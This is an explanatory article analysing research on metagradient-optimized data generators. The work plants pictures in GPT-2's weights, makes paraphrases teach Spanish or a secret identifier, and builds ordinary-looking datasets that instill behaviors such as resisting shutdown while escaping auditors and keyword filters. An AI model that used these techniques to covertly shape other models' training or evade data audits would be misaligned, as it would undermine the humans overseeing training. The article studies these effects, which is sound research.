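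If the two trained models are close and Φ does not change too steeply, F and F′ have similar values. The last part of the proof shows that their gradients are also similar, because two functions with limited curvature can't stay close throughout a region if their slopes differ greatly. This step takes the square root of the error, which turns η^(1/2)/B into η^(1/4) B^(−1/2). The √(ηT) term avoids the extra square root because the difference in noise vanishes as the new generator approaches the old one.

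In the QR code experiment, η was 0.000005, B was 1,024 and T was 96. The two terms come to

η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) ≈ 0.0015

√(ηT) ≈ 0.022

To bound the error, these must be multiplied by constants that depend on quantities Thrush and colleagues did not measure, such as how steeply Φ changes and how sharply the generator's probabilities curve. A constant of 10,000 would make the bound useless. The size of ∇F was not measured either, so the bound cannot be compared with it.

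The formula also omits a logarithmic factor that appears in the proof and would multiply the 0.0015 by about 3.6 at this learning rate. It counts T in training steps, whereas T in the proof is continuous time, with each step lasting η. Converting the proof's version to steps gives η√T, or about 0.00005, instead of √(ηT). The bound is most useful for showing which settings should help.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

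The theorem covers SGD, where equal average gradients give equal average steps, but the successful experiments used Adam. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so a difference in noise can change the average step even when the average gradients are equal. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a reasonable bound also exists for Adam but do not prove one.

The mismatch is awkward because SGD mostly failed in practice. The failure is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the average direction of the generator's update. The update could point in the right direction on average and still be too noisy to learn from in a few hundred rounds.

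The loss of a neural network is not convex either. Without convexity, two training runs with slightly different noise can move further apart at every step, much as the unstable metagradients in the previous section grew through repeated multiplication. The low learning rates and short runs probably limit this problem, but the theorem does not show this.

Another assumption fails for any model with an ordinary softmax output layer. The proof requires gradients to vary from text to text in every direction of the target's weight space, and it divides by the square root of the smallest variance. But adding the same vector to every row of the output layer raises all the token scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. No text's gradient has a component in that direction, so the smallest variance is zero. GPT-2 also uses the output matrix to embed its input tokens, but subtracting the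 same vector from every position vector cancels the change to the input. A version of the theorem that ignored such directions might still hold.

The theorem also assumes that the generator learns from the raw metagradients. GRPO rescales them within each group, so the generator's updates no longer follow ∇F′ exactly, even on average. Ye and colleagues also standardize the rewards across the whole batch and clip extreme values before passing them to GRPO.

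Finally, the theorem applies only to the training procedure inside the loop. Ye and colleagues computed rewards from one AdamW step on up to 512 texts, but later fine-tuned models for about 75 steps on 150 texts. Their Φ compared the probabilities of answers that did and did not show a target behavior. Over 100 rounds, Φ rose for all eight behaviors, but the elicitation score, which measures the behavior in the fine-tuned model's own answers, peaked earlier and then fell. For a preference for academic careers, the score fell from a peak of 0.163 to 0.077 at round 100. The drop could be due to the shorter training inside the loop or to Φ being an imperfect measure of the behavior. To deal with it, they fine-tuned test models every ten rounds and kept the generator with the highest average score.

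### Other ways to optimize training data

Researchers first optimized training data directly, without a generator. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) compressed 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten synthetic ones. After a few training steps on those ten images, a network with fixed starting weights performed almost as well as one trained on all 60,000.

*Generative Teaching Networks* (2019) trained a generator to produce the synthetic data. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025), this differs from dataset distillation in that the metagradients are used to train a generator instead of one fixed dataset. With images, the derivative can pass from the trained model through the pixels and into the generator. DPG needs reinforcement learning for the last step, from the data to the generator, because its generator writes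 text.

For text, *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) estimated how each generated instruction would influence a student model. It then paired helpful instructions with harmful ones for the same prompt and trained the teacher model that generates them to prefer the helpful ones. The pairing uses only the sign of each estimate, so a slightly helpful instruction counts as much as a very helpful one. Other researchers have used influence estimates to rewrite existing documents without training a generator.

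The closest predecessor of DPG is MASS, published a month earlier in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (Kaya and Rui, 2026). For each math problem, a model writes 12 practice problems with solutions and briefly trains on them. Each example's metagradient, measured on the original problem, is the model's reward for writing it. MASS raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard math test from 43.6% to 59.0%. Thrush and colleagues describe MASS as using a single training step, but Kaya and Rui report computing metagradients through two steps. DPG extends the idea to datasets of up to 98,304 texts, training runs of 96 steps, and targets unrelated to task performance.

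Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimsyn*, also used GRPO with a reward for each example, but they trained a model to write instructions for a larger model, which then wrote the questions and answers. Their reward was an influence estimate that accounts for Adam and takes less compute than an exact metagradient. It compares the direction of an example's Adam update with the direction that would improve performance on test questions, and ignores the size of the update. They also penalized invalid examples and kept the instruction writer close to its original behavior. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 57.0% of a set of history questions correctly after training on the resulting data, compared with 52.8% after training on the best existing dataset they tried.

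*Ask to Distill* (2026) keeps the student frozen during the search. A generator writes questions, the student answers them, and the reward comes from a frozen teacher's evaluation of those answers. This estimates, with little compute, which questions will be useful in later training. The estimate does not account for how training changes the student's weights, so it lacks information needed to search for a picture in those weights.

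## Writing images and smaller norms into the output layer

Thrush and colleagues aimed three of their five DPG experiments at GPT-2's output layer: the QR code, the number 67 and the lower norm.

In all three, the generator was prompted only to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. Prompts were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the ends of long articles were cut off. For the final tests, a fresh copy of GPT-2 was trained for 96 steps on 98,304 paraphrases, totaling at most 12.6 million tokens.

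### A picture as a target metric

Each pixel of the picture corresponds to one weight in a chosen patch of the output layer. Let P_i be the patch before training and P_c the same patch afterward. Let Y be the desired picture, with +1 for a white pixel and −1 for a black one. The loss is

mean( ln(1 + exp(−s Y ⊙ (P_c − P_i))) )

Here ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and Thrush and colleagues set the constant s to 20. The target metric Φ is the negative of this loss, so the generator is rewarded for raising white-pixel weights and lowering black-pixel weights. Decoding the picture uses only the sign of P_c − P_i.

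Suppose the desired picture is a two-by-two checkerboard and training changes the four weights as follows:

| Pixel | Desired color | Weight change | Decoded color | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Black | −0.0003 | Black | 0.6902 |
| Top right | White | +0.0002 | White | 0.6911 |
| Bottom left | White | −0.0001 | Black (wrong) | 0.6941 |
| Bottom right | Black | −0.0004 | Black | 0.6892 |

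An unchanged weight would have a loss of 0.6931, and the average here is 0.6912. Raising the bottom-left weight by 0.0002 would complete the checkerboard and lower the average loss by 0.0005. But raising the top-right weight by the same amount instead would lower the loss just as much, even though that pixel is already correct and the picture would still have an error.

The changes in this example are realistic, since 96 steps of Adam at the successful runs' learning rate of 0.000005 can move a weight by about 0.0005. With s = 20, the loss is almost a straight line over this range, so moving an already correct pixel further in the right direction lowers the loss almost as much as moving a wrong pixel by the same amount. A value of s around 10,000 would make the loss depend mainly on the wrong pixels, and might make perfect pictures easier to reach.

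### The QR code

The QR code occupied the upper-left 21-by-21 patch of the output layer, 441 of the layer's 38.6 million weights. After 200 updates of the generator, GPT-2 was trained on the generator's final paraphrases, and the signs of the weight changes in the patch formed a QR code that scanned.

The final dataset contained about 223 texts for every pixel. Thrush and colleagues generated it at a sampling temperature of 1, so the generator chose each word at random according to its probabilities. The generator had therefore learned a way of writing that produces the code even when the exact words vary. The first text in the dataset opens like an ordinary biography, with a man's name and his years of birth and death.

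This striking result comes from a single run, which Thrush and colleagues could not afford to repeat. They also did not test the generator on unseen articles during training. Since it had rewritten the same 24,576 articles 200 times, it might have learned wordings that work only for them. QR codes also contain redundant information that lets a scanner tolerate some wrong pixels, so a code can scan even if some of its 441 pixels are wrong. Larger pictures remain untested.

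It is also unclear whether the code would survive rounding or further training, since Thrush and colleagues tested neither. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. For weights between 0.0625 and 0.125, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart, roughly the largest change that training could make, so rounding to this format would probably erase many of the pixels. Further training could erase them too, because each weight would have to move back only slightly.

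They also did not measure how the data affected GPT-2's writing. Training on any set of paraphrases changes a model somewhat, so a useful test would compare this GPT-2 with one trained on paraphrases from the original generator. Ye and colleagues later used DPG to change behavior, but their target metric used a model's answers, so their results do not show how a picture in the weights affects behavior.

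### How text draws the pixels

The output-layer gradient, given earlier for a single position, adds up over all the positions in a batch. Dong and Chang write out this sum. For the weight that connects token v with the j-th number in the hidden state, it is

gradient = sum over positions of (p_v − y_v) × h_j

Here p_v is the predicted probability of token v, and y_v is 1 where v is the next token and 0 elsewhere. In the QR code experiment, each training step summed over as many as 130,000 positions.

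The weight rises if the token tends to occur more often than predicted where h_j is positive, or less often than predicted where h_j is negative. If the model's predictions were right on average in every kind of context, the positive and negative terms would cancel and the weight would hardly change. Prediction errors therefore produce the image, and a generator can change them by choosing which tokens occur, changing the contexts in which they occur, or writing contexts in which GPT-2 wrongly expects them.

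Tokens that never occur can draw pixels too, as "violin" did in the earlier toy example. Suppose the rows of the checkerboard belong to "#" and "$", and the training text has two positions, neither of which is followed by either token:

| | Hidden state | Probability of "#" | Probability of "$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (2, −1) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Position 2 | (−1, 2) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The gradient for "#" is 0.03 × (2, −1) + 0.01 × (−1, 2) = (0.05, −0.01), so the first weight falls and the second rises, which makes the row black then white. The same calculation for "$" gives (−0.01, 0.05), which makes its row white then black and completes the checkerboard.

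If "$" did come next at position 2, its gradient would become (0.99, −1.95), and both of its pixels would flip. In this example, choosing the token once has more effect than dozens of positions where the model only gives it some probability.

The tokens in the QR code's patch are probably punctuation marks and digits. Calvin University's programming exercise *Tokenization* prints GPT-2's first ten tokens, which run from the exclamation mark to the asterisk. Hugging Face's source code for the tokenizer puts single characters in their standard computer order, so the next eleven tokens are the plus sign, comma, hyphen, period, slash and the digits 0 to 5. Each pixel of the QR code would then connect one of these 21 tokens with one of the first 21 of the hidden state's 768 numbers.

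A paraphraser can easily vary some of these tokens without changing the facts, for example by joining two sentences with a comma, hyphenating a phrase or putting a date in parentheses. But GPT-2 treats a space before a word or symbol as part of its token, so the patch covers an opening parenthesis only when no space comes before it. Commas and periods are very common and usually have no space before them. A plus sign rarely appears in a biography, so its weights would change mainly through the probabilities GPT-2 gives it.

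Adam's rescaling makes such rare tokens easier to use. Without it, the weights for commas would move much further than those for plus signs. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found that Adam's average squared gradient for a token is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs in the training text.

Whether software stores tokens in the matrix's rows or columns can also affect which tokens a patch covers. EasyDeL, the library that Thrush and colleagues used to train GPT-2, puts them in columns when the output layer is separate. A square patch covers the same 21 tokens either way, and only the picture's orientation relative to them changes. For the number 67, a patch with six rows and seven columns would cover six tokens and seven hidden-state dimensions if tokens are in rows, or seven tokens and six dimensions if they are in columns.

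GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix for its input and output, which is called weight tying. This is the default in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, but EasyDeL keeps the matrices separate by default (Zare Chavoshi, 2025, *Source code for easydel.modules.gpt2.gpt2_configuration*). Thrush and colleagues do not state which arrangement they used.

If the matrices were tied, the weights for a comma would also receive a gradient from each comma that GPT-2 reads as input. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that gradients from the output side dominate early in pretraining. The balance could differ when a fully pretrained model trains for 96 more steps. DPG should work whether or not the matrices are tied, because the metagradient includes every way a text affects the final weights. With tied matrices, however, prediction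 errors at the output would explain only part of how a text changes the shared weights.

This account of the pixels is an interpretation. The gradient formula is exact, but Thrush and colleagues did not analyze which features of the paraphrases produced the picture. They could test the role of punctuation by removing it from the final dataset, retraining GPT-2 and checking which pixels change.

### The number 67

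The smaller picture, a 6-by-7 patch of 42 weights, made it practical to compare different versions of DPG. Thrush and colleagues varied how many steps GPT-2 trained for before each metagradient calculation, but always trained it for 96 steps in the final test. They also tested the generators on articles that had not appeared during training, which they had not done in the QR code run.

They kept the total at about 3.9 million generated texts in every version, so the versions with shorter training runs updated the generator more often. The norm experiment used the same design with a quarter as many updates.

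| GPT-2 training steps per update | Paraphrases per update | Generator updates for 67 | Generator updates for the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3,840 | 960 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 480 | 120 |
| 96 | 98,304 | 40 | 10 |

Only Adam with 96 steps produced a perfect picture. The first run with these settings came close, so Thrush and colleagues trained the generator again with a different random sample of articles and got all 42 pixels right. If each pixel were random, a perfect picture would appear about once in 4.4 trillion attempts, so the result was almost certainly not luck. It also makes the QR code result more convincing, because the new texts were paraphrases of unseen articles.

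The advantage of 96 steps over eight is less certain. Thrush and colleagues do not report a second run for the other versions, and one of those might also have succeeded with different articles. They describe the relationship between the number of steps and final performance as weak, although longer runs generally gave more stable results.

Still, the 96-step version succeeded with only 40 generator updates, compared with 3,840 for the one-step version. This may be because its rewards came from the same length of training as the final test, or because each update used 96 times as many texts, which should make the update's direction less noisy. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

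SGD did not produce a good picture with any number of steps, and neither did the naive reward, the shared dataset-level score described earlier. In a 96-step run, four datasets for each of 40 updates would yield 160 such scores, compared with 3.9 million separate metagradients.

Poor tuning probably does not explain these failures. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD and tuned the naive reward the same way, but did not tune the learning rate for DPG with Adam. SGD more likely failed because its scores differ from Adam's.

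### Lowering the norm

The norm experiment tested whether generated data could affect the whole output layer instead of a small patch. The target metric was the negative of the layer's norm, so texts earned higher rewards if training on them shrank the norm. Again, only DPG with Adam made reasonable progress. The one-step version stopped improving early, which suggests that metagradients through several steps help with this target too.

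The norm fell only slightly in every version. Thrush and colleagues point out that training for only 96 steps limits the possible change. If every weight moved by 0.0005, the change to the whole matrix would have a norm of about 3, so the layer's norm could fall by no more than that. With a typical weight of 0.1, the layer's norm would be about 620, making the largest possible drop around half a percent. Longer training might lower the norm further, but they did not test this.

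The setup also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but it was far too weak to explain the result. In its usual form, it would have shrunk the weights by about one part in 20 million over the 96 steps.

The output-layer gradient suggests how text can lower the norm. Under SGD, one position in a text changes half of the squared norm by approximately

η × (score of the actual next token − average score)

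The average gives more weight to tokens with higher predicted probability. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their weighted average is 0.8. Half the squared norm therefore rises by 0.4η if the text continues with "all" and falls by 1.3η if the text continues with "that".

If tokens occurred exactly as often as the model predicts, these changes would cancel on average. Text that the model consistently predicts poorly lowers the norm, because the actual next token usually scores below the average. Strings of unrelated words are very hard to predict, so DPG can lower the norm simply by making the generator write nonsense.

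The failure of SGD may still be consistent with this explanation. SGD should also favor surprising text, but the effect on the norm would be tiny. The best learning rate for SGD in this experiment was 0.000128. Even if every token scored 10 below the average, 96 steps at this rate would lower a norm of 620 by only about 0.0002. Adam can have a much larger effect because it enlarges small gradients across the whole matrix. The SGD generator may therefore have learned to write nonsense without noticeably lowering the norm. Samples from that run would help to check this, but Thrush and colleagues do not print any.

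For the naive reward, the best learning rate was 0.000001, the lowest that Thrush and colleagues tried. This would make sense if training on the naive reward's data raised the norm, since the lowest learning rate would then raise it the least.

### Readable paraphrases and word salad

Thrush and colleagues printed paraphrases of the rally co-driver's biography from several stages of training. The samples for the number 67 come from the version with 96 steps, and the samples for the norm come from the version with eight steps.

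| Generator updates | Number 67 | Lower norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mostly fluent, with a piece of programming code in one sentence | |
| 8 | | Starts as a fact sheet and then falls apart |
| 16 | Claims that the article is missing and asks for it | |
| 28 | Readable, but calls the co-driver a firefighter | |
| 40 | Offers to help, then gives a fluent biography | |
| 48 | | Unrelated words, code and several writing systems |
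| 120 | | Still names the co-driver, but is otherwise mostly nonsense |

The data for the lower norm was already breaking down after eight updates, while the generator for the number 67 was still fluent after 40, so the number of updates alone does not explain the decay. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, because eight updates with 8,192 paraphrases each come to about 66,000 texts, fewer than the 67 generator wrote for a single update. However, smaller batches may have made the lower-norm generator's training noisier, and there are no printed samples from the norm version with 96 steps.

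A careful reader would notice stray code, a request for a missing article and invented facts in the texts for the number 67, so Thrush and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing them as normal-looking Wikipedia paraphrases. But a one-billion-parameter model makes mistakes like these even without DPG, especially at a sampling temperature of 1. Samples from the original generator would show how many of the errors came from the search for the picture.

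The norm target probably rewards strange writing more than the image target does. A small image needs only 42 weights to move in the right directions, which many different sets of ordinary paraphrases may achieve. The norm depends on all 38.6 million weights, and surprising text lowers it directly. Thrush and colleagues left out the penalty for departing from the generator's original writing. Including it might have kept the norm data readable, though perhaps with an even smaller drop in the norm.

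## Producing a language or an exact string that the prompt never requests

Nobody knows in advance what training text would produce a QR code in GPT-2's weights, so the samples from those runs are hard to interpret. In their other two experiments, Thrush and colleagues chose target metrics for which the best training text is easy to guess. The generator should write Spanish to lower the target model's loss on Spanish text, and should write a particular string to lower the loss on that string.

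The generator's prompt was the usual request to paraphrase an English Wikipedia article and didn't hint at either goal. The generator never received the Spanish text or the string, and learned only from its rewards. The generator and the target model started from the same Llama 3.2 Instruct model.

### From an English biography to a Spanish story

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a short passage from a novel. Thrush and colleagues used its German, Spanish, French and Italian translations, with a separate run for each language. They split each language's roughly 5,150 passages into three parts. The target metric was the negative of the target model's loss on one part of about 2,320 passages, and they kept another part of about the same size for testing.

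In each round, the target took a single Adam step on 1,024 paraphrases, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Over 120 rounds, it trained on about 123,000 paraphrases, far fewer than for the QR code. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, then classified the language of the generator's output. With Adam, the generator learned the correct language in all four runs.

Llama 3.2 could already write Spanish, so the training only had to make Spanish a more likely response to this prompt. A Spanish training sentence has a high metagradient because training on it makes other Spanish sentences more probable. At a sampling temperature of 1, a paraphrase will occasionally contain a foreign word or phrase, and that paraphrase would tend to receive a higher reward than the other three of the same article.

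The printed samples suggest that the generator first improved in an easier way. They all respond to an article about the Armenian politician Vardan Bostanjyan. The table compares them with samples from a run that used the fasttext language classifier as the reward.

| Generator updates | Metagradient reward | fasttext reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | English fact sheet and short biography | English biography with a repetitive opening |
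| 29 | Invented English interview | Fact sheet in broken Spanish, with the correct date of birth |
| 59 | English fiction, with the politician as a character | A few Spanish words about "the year", repeated |
| 89 | Spanish dialogue with one sentence partly in English | The same kind of repetition |
| 119 | Spanish story about other people | The same kind of repetition |

With the metagradient reward, the generator switched to fiction before it switched to Spanish, which makes sense because the LAMBADA passages are stories. English dialogue probably helps a model predict Spanish dialogue a little, because both have features such as quotation marks and recurring names, and the generator can move from other English text to English dialogue in small steps.

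The last Spanish sample no longer mentions the politician, his career or his date of birth. It is therefore not a translation of the article, although Thrush and colleagues describe the generator as translating its paraphrases. The target metric did not reward keeping these details, because facts about Armenian politics do not help a model predict Spanish novels.

### Rewards based on the text alone

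The fasttext run was one of three baselines that scored each paraphrase directly, without training a target model. Its reward was the probability the classifier gave the desired language. This run produced Spanish words sooner than the metagradient did, and at 29 updates its output was still about the right person. But a classifier can recognize Spanish even in a phrase repeated dozens of times, so the reward did not push the generator toward more varied text.

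The metagradient reward should create less incentive for repetition, because a repeated phrase teaches the target little about a varied set of stories. Adam may weaken that incentive further, since one more similar text adds almost nothing to a step that is already near its full size.

The embedding baseline converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rewarded paraphrases whose numbers were close to those of the LAMBADA passages. It did not teach the generator to write in the right language. The embedding model was multilingual, and such models usually give a sentence and its translation similar numbers, so the reward may have barely distinguished Spanish from English.

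The third baseline used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Paraphrases with a smaller average distance to the LAMBADA passages received a higher reward. This baseline also failed. Two unrelated stories in Spanish are almost as far apart by this measure as a Spanish story and an English one, so text length probably affected the reward more than language did.

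The shared dataset-level reward and metagradients computed through SGD did not reliably produce the right language either. Thrush and colleagues report that the baselines produced it only rarely, when their output collapsed into a few repeated words.

### What the target model learned

One training step at such a low learning rate barely changes a model. To test whether the data was useful for longer training, Thrush and colleagues generated 10 million tokens from each trained generator and used them for roughly 150 steps of continued pretraining. They then measured perplexity on the test passages with a standard evaluation program, which scores only the last word of each passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 204 corresponds to giving the correct word a probability of about 1 in 204.

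| Training data | Spanish perplexity, Llama 3.2 Instruct | Spanish perplexity, Llama 3.2 Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204.31 | 163.01 |
| Ordinary web text | 209.55 | 160.57 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 218.41 | 144.84 |
| Metagradient reward, Adam | 31.12 | 20.18 |
| Metagradient reward, SGD | 53.62 | 33.57 |
| Shared dataset-level reward | 228.57 | 151.40 |
| Embedding reward | 206.78 | 164.19 |
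| Levenshtein reward | 212.78 | 163.38 |
| fasttext reward | 367.98 | 311.28 |
| Spanish LAMBADA passages (direct SFT) | 17.86 | 14.33 |

Direct SFT on the 2,320 LAMBADA passages used for the target metric serves as a reference point. For the Instruct model, training on the Adam data achieved 77% of direct SFT's reduction in average loss in Spanish, 75% in Italian, 71% in French and 66% in German. Training on the original generator's paraphrases slightly raised Spanish perplexity, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. Data from the fasttext run raised it much more, even though that text had received high rewards for being Spanish.

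The Adam data also worked on Llama 3.2 Base, the version without instruction training, although the generator had been optimized only for the Instruct version and the final training used different software from the search. This is better evidence of transfer than a repeat on the same model, but the two versions are closely related, and Spanish stories would help almost any language model predict Spanish stories. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a picture in the output layer would transfer, since a text's effect on particular weights depends much more on the model.

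### The unexplained success of the SGD data

Thrush and colleagues say in their introduction that generators trained with SGD-based metagradients fail even when the final target model is trained with Adam, but their perplexity results do not fit this claim well. The final models in those results were trained with Adam, and data from the SGD generator cut the Instruct model's Spanish perplexity from 204.31 to 53.62. Measured in loss, the SGD generator's data produced 55% of the improvement from direct SFT in Spanish, 44% in French, and 27% in both German and Italian.

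The SGD generator failed to write in the right language. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that its data still improved the target, but they do not explain why or include any samples.

It may have stopped at the stage the Adam generator reached after 59 updates and written English fiction. The last word of a LAMBADA passage is often a name that appeared earlier, so a model could learn to predict such a name from English stories and then do the same in Spanish. The data may instead have contained many Spanish words in text too disordered to count as Spanish. GPT-4.1 Nano had to choose one label for each text and could have labeled such text "Not Natural Language".

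Reading the data would distinguish these explanations. One could also train the target on English stories from an ordinary generator and measure its Spanish perplexity. If English fiction caused the improvement, the SGD run would be the better example of a hidden property, because a reader would see English stories and probably not expect them to improve the target's Spanish much.

### A string that nobody showed the generator

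A UUID is an identifier made of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) in five groups separated by hyphens. For this experiment, the target metric was the negative of the target model's loss on one UUID. The setup was the same as for LAMBADA, except with 360 generator updates instead of 120. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, and the generator wrote only about 370,000 paraphrases, so it could not have found the right string by luck.

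Thrush and colleagues scored the generator's output in two ways. The exact score required the whole UUID to appear in a paraphrase. The partial score was proportional to the length of the longest piece of the UUID that appeared. They set the sampling temperature to zero for these tests, so the generator always chose its most probable token. The samples again respond to the article about Bostanjyan.

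| Generator updates | Sample |
|---|---|
| 4 | A refusal to answer |
| 59 | A fact sheet about the politician |
| 109 | Zeros, separated by hyphens roughly as in a UUID |
| 159 | 824747d3-69bf-46db-b4d0-8364b0b4b4fb, followed by similar strings |
| 209, 259 and 309 | 664747d3-69bf-46db-b4d0-83649b5423fb, followed by an unrelated math problem |
| 359 | 664747d-a3cf-46db-b4d0-83649b5423fb, followed by an unrelated math problem |

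The string that appears in three samples is presumably the target. If so, the string at 159 updates already had 22 consecutive digits right. The last sample is slightly worse than the three before it, with only 31 digits and an error where the first two groups meet. It would fail the exact test and earn about two-thirds of the partial score, but Thrush and colleagues present it as showing that the generator had learned the UUID.

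With SGD or the shared dataset-level reward, the generator never wrote any part of the UUID more often than before.

### How rewards can spell out a string

The target model predicts a string one token at a time, and its loss on the string is the sum of its losses on the tokens. A text can therefore receive a higher reward for containing only part of the string, or something similar to it, such as other digits in the same layout.

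A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the secret string is "b4d0", each digit is one token, and the target model initially gives all 16 possible digits the same probability at every place. Suppose also that the target's hidden state depends only on the place in the string, and that the states for different places have nothing in common. Under one step of SGD, the output-layer gradient then gives a score of 15/16 for each correct digit and −1/16 for each wrong one, apart from a constant factor. If four paraphrases of an article contain the strings below, GRPO turns their scores into these advantages:

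| String in the paraphrase | Correct digits | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| b000 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 0000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 1234 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.9 |
| 5678 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.9 |

The generator becomes more likely to write "b000". Later samples will include variations on it, such as "b400", which has three correct digits and scores even higher. The generator can reach the full string through small improvements, as a player of the board game Mastermind finds a hidden code from the scores of earlier guesses. The metagradients depend on the string, so many rewards together can convey it, although no single reward contains it.

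The real search was harder because each digit's hidden state depends on the digits before it, and because the ordinary paraphrases contained no UUID to improve on. The samples suggest that the generator first learned the layout, using zeros as placeholders, and then filled in the digits.

The example also predicts that SGD should work, but it failed in the experiment. One possible reason is that a UUID's tokens are a small part of a paraphrase, so under SGD the larger gradients from the rest of the text may hide their effect. Adam emphasizes weights whose gradients nearly cancel, which might make the effect of a few digits easier to detect. Thrush and colleagues did not test this explanation.

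The position of the string also changed. At 159 updates, the generator wrote a list of similar strings, but from 209 updates on it wrote one copy at the start of the document. If the target metric measured the loss on the UUID with no text before it, a copy in that position would match that condition most closely, because the target model would have the same hidden states in both cases. The math problem that follows is probably filler.

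### Hidden instructions with visible results

Someone who checked only the generator's prompt would expect English paraphrases from both experiments, because the real instruction was in the reward. But a reader of the finished datasets would notice that the articles had become Spanish fiction, or that many documents began with the same identifier. A program that counted repeated strings would also find the identifier.

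The most direct way to lower a model's loss on a text is usually to train it on that text or something similar, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. Ye and colleagues forbade 7 to 45 keywords for each behavior, which blocks this approach. For a model that acts as if it lived in the nineteenth century, the forbidden keywords included "Victorian".

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to select examples from an ordinary preference dataset, where each example marks one of two answers as better. Models trained on some of the selected examples responded in a language that did not appear in those examples.

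## Inducing unrelated behavior with ordinary-looking examples

The Spanish stories and the UUID were visible in the finished data, but Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose examples give no sign of how they change a model's behavior. One of their datasets contains answers to questions about carbonara, blocked sinks and pruning roses, yet a model trained on it recommends academic careers more often. They call these "datasets with surprising side effects". Only a few dozen were known before, including a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and researchers had built each one by hand or found it by accident. Ye and colleagues used DPG and three other methods to produce such datasets automatically.

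### Three scores for a dataset

The search covered eight behaviors. Four concern safety, including resisting shutdown. The other four are answering as if it were the nineteenth century or another historical period, losing composure under criticism, preferring academic careers, and siding with a more advanced civilization against humanity.

Ye and colleagues calculated a dataset's elicitation score by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the dataset and sampling one answer to each of 75 to 96 test prompts. A language model judge scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the elicitation score is the average. An ordinary helpful answer should score 0. For example, if the prompt is whether academia or industry is better for a researcher, "it depends" scores 0 and a firm recommendation of a professorship scores 1.

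The original Qwen model sometimes shows a behavior too, so the researchers also sampled four of its answers per prompt and calculated a 95% confidence interval for its score. A dataset counts only if its score is above the top of this interval and at least three answers score above 0.

To measure naturalness, a judge compares two datasets with the same target behavior and picks the one that looks more like real training data for a general-purpose assistant. Each dataset gets a chess-style rating from 16 comparisons. Single comparisons are unreliable. When the judge had a preference in both orders, swapping the order of the datasets reversed that preference 41.7% of the time. The ratings are more reliable, at an estimated 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no noise.

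Surprisingness depends on how well auditors, which are language models, predict a dataset's effect after reading the whole dataset. In the multiple-choice version, three auditors each pick one of the eight behaviors, and the score is the fraction that don't pick the target behavior. In the open-ended version, one auditor suggests up to four effects without seeing a list, and a judge checks how closely the best suggestion matches the target.

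### A differentiable substitute for a judge

DPG can't use the elicitation score as its target metric. A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves a sampled answer unchanged, so the judge's score doesn't change either and the derivative is zero. The average score over all possible answers would change smoothly, but estimating its derivative would take many noisy samples.

Ye and colleagues therefore used fixed reference answers. For each test prompt x, other language models wrote answers that clearly show the behavior (y⁺) and neutral answers that do not (y⁻). A judge checked them, and the first four acceptable answers of each kind went into the target metric:

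Φ = average over prompts of [ log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) ]

Here p is the probability that the trained model assigns to an answer, and each logarithm is averaged per token. The metric needs no sampling or judge during the search, and it is differentiable in the model's weights.

The following invented values show why the neutral answers matter. The prompt asks for career advice.

| | Academic answer | Neutral answer | Φ |
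|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| After training on dataset A | −2.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| After training on dataset B | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

Dataset A raises the probability of the academic answer more than dataset B does, but it raises the probability of the neutral answer just as much. Dataset A may just have taught the model the usual style of advice. Subtracting the neutral answer's probability removes this shared effect, so only dataset B raises Φ.

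In an early experiment on the preference for academic careers, data from a generator trained with this metric had an average elicitation score of 0.156. Leaving out the neutral answers reduced the score to 0.095, and data from the untrained generator scored 0.04 to 0.05.

The generator, another copy of Qwen3-1.7B, rewrote answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. As in the UUID experiment, it learned about the goal only through its rewards.

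The source text mattered more than the form of the metric. In this comparison, data from the trained generator scored 0.142 when it rewrote Stack Exchange answers. The score was only 0.029 when it rewrote examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data, and 0.034 when it rewrote Tulu 3's subset of real chatbot conversations. Neither score was better than without DPG. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference. Stack Exchange answers may leave more room for changes in tone and opinion, but the comparison covered only one behavior.

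### Over-optimization

Φ kept rising through all 100 rounds of DPG, while the elicitation score rose and then fell. The score peaked between rounds 20 and 50 in seven of the eight runs, and at round 90 in the run for resisting shutdown.

One likely reason is that Φ compares answers that the model would almost never write word for word. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^87. Training can make the academic answer far more likely than the neutral one while both remain extremely unlikely, and the model's actual answers may be about something else. Φ also rises when the neutral answers become less likely, even if the model writes nonsense in their place rather than showing the target behavior.

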